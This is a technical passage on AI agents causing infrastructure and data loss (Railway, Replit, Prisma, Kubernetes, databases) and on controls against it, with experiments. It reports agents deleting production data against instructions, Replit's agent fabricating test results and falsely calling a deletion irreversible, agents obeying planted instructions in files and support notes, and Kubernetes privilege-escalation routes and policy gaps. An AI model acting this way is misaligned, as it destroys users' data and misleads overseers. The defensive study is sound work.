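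The provider's interface is the easiest cause to test because someone else had made nearly the same mistake eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes using the same Railway API to delete one of two conflicting volumes and picking the one with the production data. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway therefore knew that its interface could turn an ordinary mistake into a serious loss. The thread also suggests that Abdelwahab was optimistic in remarking that a human knows the difference between production and staging.

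The employee told antjanlaban that the volume couldn't be recovered, but Railway restored the PocketOS volume two weeks later. Customers therefore can't count on Railway to restore a lost volume. The first customer's data may also have been recoverable without support knowing it, or the two cases may have differed in a way that neither account describes.

According to Crane, Railway's chief executive responded to the news by writing that this shouldn't be possible and "We have evals for this." Railway does continuously test its own dashboard agent, by Abdelwahab's account, and that agent stages destructive changes for a user to review. The PocketOS agent instead sent a raw request with a token from a file. Even good evaluations of the dashboard agent would not have covered the request that caused the damage.

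The role permitted the deletion and the agent chose it, so the incident could be both user error and AI error, though Amazon calls it "user error, not AI error." Amazon is right that an engineer or an ordinary script with the same role could have deleted the environment, but an engineer might not have chosen to. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more frequent with AI tools, but it gives no figures.

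The evidence doesn't point to a single cause in any of the three cases. At PocketOS, a better decision by the agent, a token with fewer permissions or a deletion that Railway could undo would each have prevented the loss. The last two are easier to put in place and to check, because they don't depend on predicting what a model will do.

### An experiment with a privileged agent

Goel's small GPT-5.1 experiment, in which an agent used authority its task didn't need, also tested a simple defence in each of its four synthetic scenarios.

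| What was wrong in the scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had a general command tool but needed only file tools | Allow only listed tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A file in the repository contained planted instructions | Filter the content | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The environment held secrets | Remove the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
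| A pipeline script sent secrets out | Check the script against a policy | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The last row matters most for infrastructure work. A deployment pipeline is a series of automated steps that builds software and puts it into service, often with production credentials. An agent confined to a container can start the pipeline and so cause changes that its own credentials would not allow. Goel calls this privilege amplification. Checking the script prevented this without making the agent fail at its task. The runs also got shorter because the agent made fewer exploratory calls.

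The other defences had drawbacks. Restricting the tools cut successful runs from seven in ten to six in ten. Filtering planted instructions added almost 54 minutes, mostly from retries. It still left half the runs unsafe, because the instructions were inside text the agent needed to read.

The results for the defences are as tentative as the rest of this small experiment. With zero unsafe runs in ten, the true rate could still be about one in four, and Goel designed each defence for the scenario it faced. The behaviour counted as "unsafe" also ranges from using an unnecessary tool to sending a secret over the network. The agent could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start a pipeline, but no scenario tested whether it would delete a volume or edit a policy. The experiment is decent evidence that this agent would use credentials within its reach, which is how the trouble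 at PocketOS started, but it can't show how often an agent would go on to delete something.

### Scoped tokens

A scoped token grants only part of its owner's authority by limiting the resources it covers, the operations it allows, or both. If the agent at PocketOS had used a token limited to domain operations, Railway would have checked the token and refused the deletion request.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether such a token was available. Crane complains that every Railway token gave full control. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access: a whole account, one workspace, one project (down to a single environment), or whatever a user grants to a third-party app. PocketOS had the account-wide kind. The first three kinds restrict where a token works, but Abdelwahab describes no limit on what it can do there. A token for managing production domains would presumably need access to the production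 project, and might still have been able to delete its volume. A project token for staging would have been safe, but it couldn't have managed production domains. Crane's broader complaint, that he couldn't limit a token to one type of operation, therefore seems mostly right.

DataTalks.Club needed to limit which resources Claude could access, because Claude's job was to delete duplicate cloud resources and a token that forbade deletion would have made that impossible. If the new website had been in a separate AWS account, Claude's credentials would not have worked on the course platform, and the destroy command would have failed on every production resource. Grigorev is now considering separate accounts for development and production.

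At Amazon, the agent had the permissions of the engineer operating it, and those permissions were the problem. Goel recommends tokens that let an agent act on a user's behalf without ever exceeding that user's authority. They wouldn't have helped in this case, but they are sensible when an agent serves people with less access than its own account.

Railway now also offers an MCP server that uses short-lived tokens, keeps them off the user's disk, and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach. Adopting it does not remove old tokens that a customer has forgotten in configuration files.

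### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, a successful request schedules the removal and leaves time to cancel it. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post, sets out how Railway built this for volumes:

1. The server checks that the user may access the environment. For a destructive change it also requires an administrator, and a second login factor if the user has set one up.
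2. It writes a future deletion time on the volume's record and emails the administrators.
3. It waits 48 hours for a signal to cancel or override the deletion.
4. If somebody cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
5. If the time runs out, another process destroys the data on disk and cleans up the records.

The delay was optional in the code. If a request lacked the delay setting, or the details that identified the user and the change, the same function deleted the volume immediately. As a result, volumes deleted through the dashboard got the delay, but those deleted through the API did not. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and began delaying the deletion of backups.

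That change would have given Crane two days to undo the agent's request, though it would not have stopped the agent from making it. He noticed well within that time. The delay helps less when nobody is watching or when the agent's credentials also let it override the wait.

Grigorev chose a related safeguard, deletion protection, which prevents AWS from deleting a database until somebody turns the protection off. He enabled it in both AWS and Terraform. It would have interrupted the destroy operation at the database, but he acknowledges that an agent with enough permission could turn it off and continue.

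Neither safeguard covers the data plane. After a database command destroyed the tables of a children's education business, docrocket-mad asked Railway for the same recovery PocketOS had received (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). According to the reply marked as the solution, Railway couldn't help without a backup the customer had made. The volume was intact, and to Railway the command run inside it was valid.

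### Backups outside the agent's reach

At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the data survived in a copy that the agent's credentials couldn't reach. Kaya and colleagues make the same observation about both cases and about the Replit agent that deleted a production database in July 2025. Such a copy helps the team restore lost data after the last step in the sequence, but it doesn't prevent any of the steps.

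Both customers were lucky, because neither had arranged the copy or could see it, and each had to wait for the provider's staff to find it. A team that wants to rely on a backup needs to store it where the agent's credentials don't work, and to have restored from it at least once.

Grigorev's new arrangement covers the second requirement well. AWS makes its usual backup at 2 a.m. each night. About an hour later, a scheduled program builds a new database from that backup, runs a simple query, and stops the database to save money. The previous night's copy is then deleted. This tests recovery daily and leaves a recent replica ready to start.

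Grigorev also keeps copies in separate storage that Terraform doesn't manage, so a `terraform destroy` can't delete them. But if the copies are in the same AWS account, an agent with administrator credentials could still delete them directly. His main protection against that is his decision to stop agents from running Terraform commands at all, which also gives up most of the convenience he wanted from an agent.

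Restoring a backup can also destroy data. According to Railway's guide to Postgres backups, restoring one removes any newer backups. An agent that restores last week's backup by mistake could therefore delete yesterday's. A team that lets an agent repair its database may want to choose the backup itself.

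## Kubernetes clusters

Kubernetes, like Terraform, works from a written description of what should exist. Terraform acts on its description only when somebody runs it, whereas a Kubernetes cluster constantly compares its programs with their descriptions and corrects any difference. A description called a Deployment might specify three copies of a shop's checkout program. Each running copy is a pod, made up of one or more containers. If a pod's machine fails, a controller starts a replacement pod on another machine. If somebody edits the Deployment to use a new version of the program, the controller replaces all three pods. If somebody sets the number of copies to zero, the controller stops all three.

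This makes some of an agent's mistakes nearly harmless and others persistent. If an agent kills a healthy pod, the cluster starts another, but if the agent puts a wrong value in the Deployment, the cluster keeps enforcing that value until somebody corrects it.

### Verbs, resources and namespaces

Requests to read or change the cluster normally go to its API server, which allows or rejects them. Most clusters use role-based access control (RBAC) to determine which requests are allowed. A role permits certain verbs, such as `get`, `list` or `create`, on resources such as pods within one namespace (Expel's *Understanding role-based access control in Kubernetes*). A ClusterRole can cover the whole cluster. A binding gives either kind of role to a person or to a service account, which is the identity a program uses to call the API server. An operations agent normally has its own service account,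 unless it uses the credentials of the engineer who started it.

Kubernetes roles can only grant permissions, so an agent has every permission in the cluster that any of its roles allows. *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, Kubernetes' official hardening guidance, advises against roles that cover "all resources", because they also cover resource types added to the cluster later.

### Permissions that lead to further permissions

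Some permissions let their holder obtain others. Kubernetes keeps passwords, keys and tokens in objects called secrets, and an agent that reads a secret can use it to reach other systems, such as a production database outside the cluster. The `list` verb returns the contents of secrets as well as their names, so it exposes them just as `get` does.

Engineers often run commands inside a container to find out why a program is failing. These commands run with the container's access, so an agent that runs them in a payments program's container can do much of what that program can do.

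An agent that may create pods in a namespace can get at the secrets there, even without permission to read them, because a new pod can use the secrets in its namespace. The pod can also run as any service account there. The Kubernetes documentation describes boundaries inside a namespace as weak for this reason, and recommends separate namespaces for programs that need different levels of trust.

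An agent that can issue service-account tokens can obtain a credential for an account with more permissions than its own. Editing roles is less dangerous by default because the API server stops callers from writing a role with permissions they lack. The verbs `escalate` and `bind` remove that protection, and `impersonate` lets the caller act as somebody else.

The most misleading permission is probably `get` on `nodes/proxy`, which sounds read-only but lets the holder run commands in every pod on the machines it covers. Those commands bypass the audit log. Monitoring tools used to need this permission. Kubernetes (2026) announced in April that finer-grained access was stable, and according to Techzine's *Kubernetes v1.36 enhances security and AI support*, monitoring tools no longer depend on the broad version. An agent that inherits an old monitoring role may still have the broad permission.

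### Scaling, restarting and deleting a namespace

People notice these effects sooner, and the effects spread less. RBAC Atlas' *Update Deployment Scale (Resource Abuse/DoS)* rates permission to scale Deployments as high risk, but classifies the risk as denial of service. An agent with this permission can stop a program, or start so many copies that the cluster runs out of resources. The agent gains no new access, and restoring the original number of copies usually ends the outage.

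Deleting a namespace is much worse. It removes the programs and may also delete their storage volumes, depending on how the team set them up. But the team finds out within minutes, knows roughly what it has lost, and can recreate most of the objects from version control. When an agent reads a secret, nothing stops working, so the team may not know there is anything to repair. It also has to work out what the secret gives access to before it can limit the damage.

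An operation with a limited effect can still require a broad permission. Scaling has its own endpoint in the Kubernetes API, `deployments/scale`, as OKD's *Scale autoscaling v1* documents, so a role can allow scaling and nothing else. Restarting a Deployment has no endpoint of its own. The standard command makes a small change to the Deployment's description of its pods, and permission to make that change also lets the agent change which program the pods run and which service account they use. An agent trusted only to restart programs therefore has something close to permission to create pods.

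### What a role cannot express

A role can let an agent change how many copies of the checkout program run, but it can't stop the agent from setting that number to zero. When the API server checks a role, it looks only at the request's verb and the resource's type, namespace and name, not at the request's content. *KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025), a design proposal for Kubernetes, gives three reasons for this design. Some requests have no content, reading the content of requests that will fail anyway wastes computing power, and other software may alter the content before the API server stores it.

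An admission policy can check the content of a change. The API server evaluates the policy after the role check and before storing the change. The policy is an expression that can refer to the old and new versions of the object and to the caller.

In a hypothetical example, a cluster is short of memory, and an agent decides that the checkout program can stop overnight. The team's policy allows agents to run any number of copies above zero.

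1. The agent sends the API server an edit to the Deployment called `checkout`, changing `replicas`, the number of copies, from 3 to 0.
2. The API server reads the attached token and identifies the caller as the agent's service account.
3. It checks whether this account may edit Deployments in this namespace. The account may, so the request continues.
4. It finds a policy that applies to edits of Deployments by agents. The policy's expression is `object.spec.replicas > 0`.
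5. It evaluates the expression against the edited Deployment. Zero isn't greater than zero, so the result is false.
6. It refuses the request with an error that names the policy and the failed expression. It stores nothing, no controller acts, and the three pods keep running.

The policy has no effect without a second object, called a binding, which determines where the policy applies and what happens when a request fails the check. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* lists three possible actions: `Deny` refuses the request, `Warn` lets it through with a warning to the caller, and `Audit` lets it through and records the failure. An agent can carry on after a warning, so only `Deny` blocks the request.

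A policy that covers Deployments can also miss `kubectl scale`, the usual way of scaling them, because the command uses a separate scaling address. *Restrict Scale*, a sample policy for another policy tool, Kyverno, includes extra rules for that address. Red Hat's *OPA Gatekeeper is not enforcing deployment replicas using oc or kubectl scale* describes a customer whose limit on copies didn't work for this reason or a closely related one. Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies*, a tutorial updated in July 2026, defines a policy that requires at least two copies. It then includes an exercise in which readers try to scale a Deployment to zero, but doesn't give the result. The command will probably succeed, because the policy lists only Deployments and not the scaling address.

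Käldström describes the general method as granting too much in the role and denying part of it in the policy, and lists several drawbacks. A team has to activate the policy before the role, or nothing restricts the agent until the policy takes effect. If the agent asks the cluster whether it may scale the program, the answer is yes, and the agent discovers the restriction only when a request fails. Admission policies also don't apply to reads, so a team has to use roles to limit which secrets an agent sees.

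Permission to edit policies carries a lot of authority, because anyone who can create a policy can block every change to the cluster, and anyone who can delete one can remove the restriction on the agent. Kubernetes 1.37, released in August 2026, includes a beta feature that loads policies from files on the API server (Jimenez Cerrada (2026), in *Kubernetes 1.37*). Cloud Native Now's *Kubernetes v1.37 Enhances Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2026) reports that this closes a gap that let people with administrative permissions avoid the checks. Käldström's own remedy would let a role carry conditions on content. Its first trial version was planned for the same release, but Jimenez Cerrada's review of the release's security changes doesn't mention it.

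### A reference architecture for operations agents

*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, published in October 2026, combines these controls with others in a design for agents that run Kubernetes clusters. Its central assumption is that an attacker can take over the agent completely. The attacker might plant an instruction in a log line, operate a tool server the agent uses, influence the scripts it writes, or be a junior employee who asks the agent for something they are not allowed to do themselves. The threat model also covers mistakes the agent makes without an attacker. It treats the API server, the machines' operating systems and the policy software as trusted, but not the model or anything the model reads.

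The design has seven technical layers:

| Layer | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Identity | Separate service accounts for agents and tool servers, with short-lived tokens |
| Authorisation and admission | Read-only roles by default, and admission policies for agents' changes |
| Execution isolation | Temporary sandboxes, without credentials, for scripts the agent writes |
| Network | No connections except to the gateway, the model and the name service |
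| Tool mediation | A gateway that checks the arguments of each tool call |
| Data and secrets | Tool servers that keep credentials and remove secrets from their replies |
| Runtime detection | Software that watches for unexpected behaviour, and a rehearsed way to cut the agent off |

In all of these, the rules for approval and spending depend on the action and the environment. In production, the agent can read freely and propose changes for a person to merge. It needs approval to make a change directly, and it can't delete anything. Its roles don't let it run commands in containers, read secrets, issue tokens or edit roles, for the reasons given in the hardening guidance.

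According to the paper, runaway repairs are the most likely harm because they don't need an attacker. An agent might keep restarting a program when the real problem is a failing database, making the incident worse each time. The design limits the number of changes to any one object and hands the incident to a person when the changes don't help.

None of the layers has been tested experimentally. The paper rates how well each layer covers ten kinds of threat, but the ratings are the author's judgment, and its four attack walkthroughs are theoretical. It proposes experiments to measure how often attacks succeed with different layers in place, whether each layer still works when the ones above it are turned off, how much the controls slow the agent, and how many approvals staff must give.

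The sample admission policy shows why testing matters. In one walkthrough, an attacker plants an instruction in a log line for the agent to scale the checkout program to zero. The attack has to defeat three independent controls, the last of which is the admission policy. As printed, that policy applies only to service accounts in a namespace called `agents`. But agents in this design can't contact the API server. Tool servers in another namespace call it for them, using the tool servers' own accounts, so the policy wouldn't cover the request. Elsewhere the paper recommends matching those accounts as well, which would fix this. The identity layer also lets the agent act under the name of the engineer who made the request, and in that case the policy would again not apply.

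The policy may have another gap. It accepts any request that doesn't specify a number of copies, and that number is optional in the scaling format. Kubernetes may treat a zero there as a missing value, in which case the policy would allow the scale-to-zero request it is meant to block. The paper calls its samples illustrative, so these problems are not a good reason to reject the design, but a team that copied the policy without trying it could rely on a control that didn't work. Testing each layer on its own, as proposed, would probably find all three problems in an afternoon.

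A restart can be unwise even when a correct policy permits it. The paper leaves that judgment to the people who approve changes, and acknowledges that they get tired of approving them.

### Widening permissions in stages

A team that has run a diagnostic agent on Kubernetes describes a more gradual approach in InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes*. Each investigation runs as a separate job with a time limit, which is 15 minutes in the example, and its credentials expire when the job ends. The same agent goes through four phases, and the team changes its permissions between them:

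| Phase | What the agent may do | Main conditions for the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Read data; staff review its conclusions afterwards | 100 incidents, over 95% accurate diagnoses, no unsafe attempts |
| Read-only assist | Recommend a diagnosis during an incident | 150 incidents, over 90% agreement from operators |
| Limited remediation | Make low-risk changes after approval | 100 changes, over 99% successful, under 1% rolled back |
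| Autonomous | Resolve routine incidents alone | None |

The agent drops back a phase if its accuracy falls below 92% over thirty days, if staff reverse more than 2% of its changes, or if it acts outside its permitted scope.

With exactly 100 changes, "over 99%" means no failures. An agent with a true failure rate of 3% would still meet that standard about one time in twenty. The changes also come from routine incidents, so a perfect record is weak evidence about rare and more damaging mistakes.

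The sample role for limited remediation allows more than the low-risk changes the article describes. It adds `patch` and `delete` on pods, logs and events. Deleting a pod is a normal way to restart it, but a restart doesn't require deleting events, which are part of the cluster's record of what happened. The role also grants these permissions whether or not anybody has approved a change, so software outside RBAC has to handle the approval step.

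### What MCP servers for Kubernetes restrict

Many teams connect an agent to a cluster through a ready-made MCP server, and the server's defaults may matter more than any published architecture. Red Hat's server defaults to full control of the cluster, limited only by the permissions of the credential it uses, according to Red Hat's *Kubernetes MCP server AI powered cluster management* (2025). Users can choose a read-only or non-destructive mode instead. Microsoft's server for Azure, `aks-mcp`, starts read-only and makes changes only if the user selects a higher level of access, according to a June 2026 guide from mcp.directory.

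Another popular server, `mcp-server-kubernetes`, has a "non-destructive" mode in which the agent can read, create and update but not delete (Glama's *MCP Server Kubernetes*). In a variant of this server, the mode turns off tools including those for deleting pods, Deployments and namespaces, according to its instructions on Glama. The mode's name can be misleading, because the agent can still create a pod, and so may reach every secret and service account in the namespace. It can presumably also scale a program to zero, since that is an update. The example configuration names the restricted server `kubernetes-readonly`, although it still allows creates and updates.

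A true read-only mode prevents changes, but it doesn't necessarily keep secrets from the agent. One read-only server listed by Glama includes a tool that decodes the text format in which Kubernetes stores secrets. Another Glama description of the server, apparently newer, also lists a setting that blocks access to chosen types of resource. `mcp-server-kubernetes` hides secret values when the agent requests secrets directly, but not when a program has printed them in its logs.

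These modes also restrict only the MCP server's own tools. If the user doesn't specify a credentials file, Red Hat's server looks for one in the usual places (Archestra's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for Kubernetes and OpenShift*), and on an engineer's laptop it will often find the engineer's own. An agent that can also run commands on that laptop could use the same credentials directly, bypassing the server and its read-only setting.

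For production, the server's instructions recommend a dedicated service account with read-only access (*kubernetes mcp server*). The cluster then rejects any change attempted with that account, no matter which program sends the request. Kubernetes' built-in `view` role is a reasonable starting point because it doesn't allow reading secrets.

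## Databases

A database server runs a statement if the account that sent it has permission. Safeguards around cloud volumes don't cover these statements. The damage from an agent's mistake depends mostly on which statements its account may run and whether a backup or the engine (the software that stores the data and runs the statements) can reverse them.

### The statements that do most harm

Relational databases such as PostgreSQL and MySQL keep data in tables, which programs read and change using a language called SQL. Some SQL statements change the rows in a table, while others create, alter or remove the tables themselves. The two kinds usually require separate permissions, so an account that can't remove a table may still be able to delete every row in it.

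`DROP TABLE` removes a table and everything in it. `TRUNCATE` removes all the rows but keeps the empty table. `DELETE` and `UPDATE` normally include a filter, such as "orders placed before 2020", and without one they apply to every row. An unfiltered delete loses as much data as a truncation. An unfiltered update can be harder to spot, because the table still has the right number of rows and only the values are wrong.

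A schema change alters the structure of a table. Removing a column deletes its data, and converting a column to a type that holds shorter text or smaller numbers can cut values short. If a series of schema changes fails halfway, the application may not work with the resulting mix of old and new structures.

Some engines also delete data automatically once it reaches a certain age. If an agent shortens this limit to save space, the engine deletes all data older than the new limit, sometimes immediately and sometimes days later, even though the agent never sent a delete statement.

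A new administrator account destroys nothing by itself, but it can outlast the agent's own credentials, and restoring a backup doesn't always remove it.

### A dropped table in a rolled-back transaction

A transaction groups statements so that they take effect together or not at all. `BEGIN` opens it, `COMMIT` makes the changes permanent, and `ROLLBACK` discards them. People use transactions to try out changes safely, and an agent might do the same. For example, it might drop a table called `orders` inside a transaction to find out what depends on it, intending to roll back.

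| Statement | PostgreSQL | MySQL |
|---|---|---|
| `BEGIN` | Opens a transaction | Opens a transaction |
| `DROP TABLE orders` | Removes the table provisionally | Commits the transaction, then removes the table for good |
| `ROLLBACK` | Brings the table back with all its rows | Has nothing left to undo |

If an agent drops a table during a MySQL transaction, it can't undo the drop by rolling back. MySQL commits any open transaction before it changes a table's structure, so the agent's earlier changes in that transaction become permanent too. The rollback doesn't produce an error, so the agent may go on as if the table were back.

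Kaya and colleagues ran this sequence on four engines. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, while MySQL and the closely related MariaDB lost it. When they deleted rows instead of dropping the table, the rollback restored the data on all four.

PostgreSQL can roll back a transaction only until it commits. It can't roll back `DROP DATABASE`, which it refuses to run inside a transaction. Most tools commit each statement automatically unless the caller opens a transaction, so an agent can undo a statement this way only if it opened a transaction first.

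### What an engine can undo after a commit

Once a change is permanent, the outcome depends on what the engine keeps by default. Kaya and colleagues collected these defaults from the vendors' documentation.

| Engine | What it keeps by default | What this doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra, a distributed database | A snapshot taken before each drop or truncation | Row deletions and updates |
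| ClickHouse, an analytics database | Dropped tables, for eight minutes | Truncations, row deletions and updates |
| Valkey, an in-memory store | The last saved copy, until the next save | A command that empties every database, which overwrites the copy as well |
| PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB, SQLite | Nothing that undoes a committed change directly | All committed changes |
| MongoDB, a document database, and OpenSearch, a search engine | Nothing until the team sets up backups | All changes |

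Many engines can also keep a log of every change, which lets a team restore an old backup and replay the changes up to the moment before the mistake. MySQL keeps this log by default, but MariaDB doesn't, and PostgreSQL archives its log only if someone turns archiving on. Replaying the log usually requires a backup to start from, so a team that has only the log may be unable to recover its data.

### Replit, July 2025

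In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a software-development platform. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, an online community and events business for software entrepreneurs, had been blogging about the experience, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database, Tom's Hardware reports. He had declared a code freeze, a temporary ban on all changes, as Nolan (2025) also describes in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. The agent later acknowledged that it had disregarded an instruction to show him every proposed change first, according to SFist (2025). It also reportedly produced fabricated test results and fake data, according to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Replit*.

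The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. The Stack, a technology news site, observed that he seemed to believe it, although Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covers database changes. Kaya and colleagues note that the rollback did restore the data.

A false report of permanent data loss can cause further harm. Replit's rollback discards everything done after the checkpoint, so a user who believed the agent and started rebuilding by hand would have had to lose that work to recover the original data. After a deletion, it is safer to stop the agent and try the platform's recovery tools before changing anything else.

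### A live database in place of a disposable one, July 2026

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes a database loss that began with a command whose name suggests a harmless comparison. The article relies on the developer's own Reddit post, so this case has weaker support than Replit's.

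The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a live database at Supabase, a hosting service, and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the schema. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages schema changes. To compare two versions of a schema, Prisma may need a "shadow database", a disposable database it empties and rebuilds from a folder of saved changes. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma then emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder.

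The reset affected all 22 tables. It removed users, reviews, almost 130 entries about software tools and 21 saved comparisons. Two tables disappeared completely because the old folder didn't contain their definitions. A few minutes later, the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups and other copies restored part of the lost data, but the developer still had to rebuild the site. The consequences were modest because it was a personal project.

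A scan of the command for dangerous words such as `DROP` would have found none, because Prisma, rather than the agent, wrote the destructive statements. A single argument determined which database received them. Antipov recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default, and confirmation before commands that change a schema. A separate test database would have helped most, because the developer wanted the agent to change schemas and so couldn't simply remove that permission.

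### Twenty-two scripted mistakes

Incidents can't show how often a particular control would have worked. Kaya and colleagues tried to measure this in a preregistered study completed in November 2026. They published their hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

In the first part, a script rather than an AI model applied 22 typical mistakes to PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, including dropped tables, mass deletions, bad schema changes and new administrators. The databases held the records of an invented shop, with separate production and staging copies. In production, every fiftieth record carried a legal-hold marker, and Kaya and colleagues used these protected records to measure loss. After each mistake, the script ran a recovery drill with whatever means the set-up provided. The researchers counted a loss as permanent only if protected records were still missing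 or altered after the drill.

One mistake, a retention setting that deletes data later, didn't apply to these four engines. Several others didn't apply to SQLite, which has no user accounts.

| Engine | Mistakes that caused permanent loss without a backup | The same with the documented minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | None |
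| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |

Without a backup, only one of the 21 mistakes, dropping a table in a transaction that was then rolled back, had different outcomes on different engines. Kaya and colleagues had predicted differences for at least 30% of the mistakes. Their choice of engines partly explains the result, since none of the four has a built-in way to restore a dropped table after a commit.

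In the drill, the backup methods that the vendors document recovered every protected row that was lost. This is a good test of whether the methods work, but it was an easy case because the script made each backup just after loading the data, and nobody did any legitimate work between the backup and the mistake. The SQLite backup was a plain copy of the file, so restoring it in a real shop would also lose every order placed since the copy.

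In the drill, an administrator account created by the mistake survived the restore on MySQL and MariaDB, because a backup of the application's databases doesn't include the server's accounts. A team could easily miss such an account, so it has to check the list of accounts separately after restoring either system. The method used for PostgreSQL restores the whole server, including its accounts.

### Least privilege and a keyword denylist

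A denylist is a list of forbidden patterns. Software between the agent and the database refuses any statement that matches one. Kaya and colleagues tested a simple denylist that looks for keywords and a stronger one that first tidies up spacing and comments, then checks for more patterns, such as an update without a filter. They compared both with least privilege, set up according to each vendor's guidance, under which the agent's account may read, add, change and delete rows but may not drop, truncate or restructure tables.

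The table counts each mistake once for every engine on which it caused permanent loss when the agent had full permissions. It leaves out SQLite, where accounts can't be used to enforce least privilege.

| Kind of mistake | Cases | Least privilege prevented | Stronger denylist prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Updating many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
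| Changing the schema | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Dropping a table with a found credential | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Running a staging clean-up on production | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wording a statement to avoid the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping a table in a rolled-back transaction | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 29 | 38 |

The totals probably overstate how well the denylist works, because the same people wrote the denylist and the mistakes in the same week. The denylist refuses updates that have no filter, and both mass-update mistakes lack one, so it was almost certain to score perfectly on them. A real agent might write an update with a filter that matches far too many rows, which the denylist would allow. Least privilege had a similar advantage with schema changes, because it forbids all of them.

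The denylist also missed one harmful schema change, converting a column to a narrower type. In the row about found credentials, it blocked the word `DROP` but did not stop the agent from logging in as somebody else. In the Prisma incident, a denylist that checked the agent's own statements would probably have blocked nothing.

Using both controls prevented 41 of the 53 losses. Neither could stop a clean-up meant for staging from running on production data, because every statement in it was valid and permitted, and only the choice of tables was wrong. Separate accounts for staging and production would address that mistake more directly than a longer list of forbidden words.

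### Small models on nine engines

In the second part, Kaya and colleagues let agents make their own mistakes. They ran 9,468 trials across nine engines, using six open-weight models small enough to run on one laptop. Four of the models have between 8 and 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The other two, which were used in fewer trials, were a 4-billion-parameter model and a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

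Each agent could run statements, list the objects in the database and write a final report. Most tasks contained a hazard that the instructions didn't mention. In one, the agent was told that the disk was 95% full and asked to free space, much like in the disk-space task on the build server. In another, it was asked to tidy up production and given a list of five tables that the application used, which didn't include a backup copy of the orders. Other tasks were ordinary, such as marking one order as shipped.

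The trials ran without prepared backups, so the agent's damage was permanent unless the engine's defaults could undo it. The four main models produced 432 trials on the core tasks for each combination of engine and permission set-up. The table covers eight of the nine engines and omits Kafka, which is a message broker.

| Engine | Any permanent loss, default permissions | Original rows lost, default permissions | Original rows lost, least privilege |
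|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 14 | 13 |
| Valkey | 57 | 48 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 21 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 31 | 29 |
| SQLite | 67 | 27 | Not applicable |

All figures are out of 432, except that ClickHouse's with default permissions are out of 431.

Agents destroyed protected data in 62 of the 432 Cassandra trials, and Cassandra ended with zero losses because its automatic snapshots reversed them all, not because the agents were more careful. ClickHouse had the most losses before the drill, 68, but recovering dropped tables cut this to 17 and moved it from last to second among the nine engines.

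The researchers added the recovery drill for Cassandra and ClickHouse after seeing the first results, and they ran it seconds after the mistake. ClickHouse normally keeps a dropped table for eight minutes, so a team that noticed the loss the next morning would not get the table back this way.

Across all nine engines with default permissions, agents permanently destroyed protected data in 392 trials. In more than half of these, 215, they destroyed only the backup copy of the orders table. In 154 of the 215, they followed the tidy-up instruction literally and removed everything that wasn't on the list. In the other 61, they dropped the backup to free disk space. These cases reasonably count as losses because a team may be relying on that copy, but no customer's order disappeared. They also show why a team needs to keep its backups out of the agent's reach.

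The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine. With default permissions, the four main models caused permanent loss in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials. Agents could still do harm on an engine they used poorly. On Valkey, no main model completed half of the ordinary tasks, but the models lost protected data in 19% of the hazardous ones, about the same as on PostgreSQL. An agent can empty a Valkey database with a one-word command, without understanding anything about the data.

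### Why original rows stayed exposed

Least privilege sharply reduced total losses on most engines, from 59 to 22 on PostgreSQL and from 66 to 30 on MySQL. But the number of trials that lost original rows hardly changed on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch or ClickHouse. On the first three, least privilege mainly prevented the removal of the backup copy. On ClickHouse, it had little left to prevent because the drill had already restored dropped tables.

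The original rows stayed exposed because the vendors' guidance still allows the database account to delete and change rows. An ordinary application needs these permissions to cancel an order or close a customer's account, and the database engine can't distinguish a justified deletion from a mistaken one. Many of the losses came from deletions that the permissions allowed.

One task asked for a summary of recent support notes, one of which contained a planted instruction to delete all cancelled orders. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, ClickHouse and SQLite, agents that read the note followed the instruction in 35–48% of trials. With default permissions, this task accounted for 11 of PostgreSQL's 21 losses of original rows and 10 of MySQL's 31. The numbers were the same under least privilege, because the agents deleted rows using permissions they still had.

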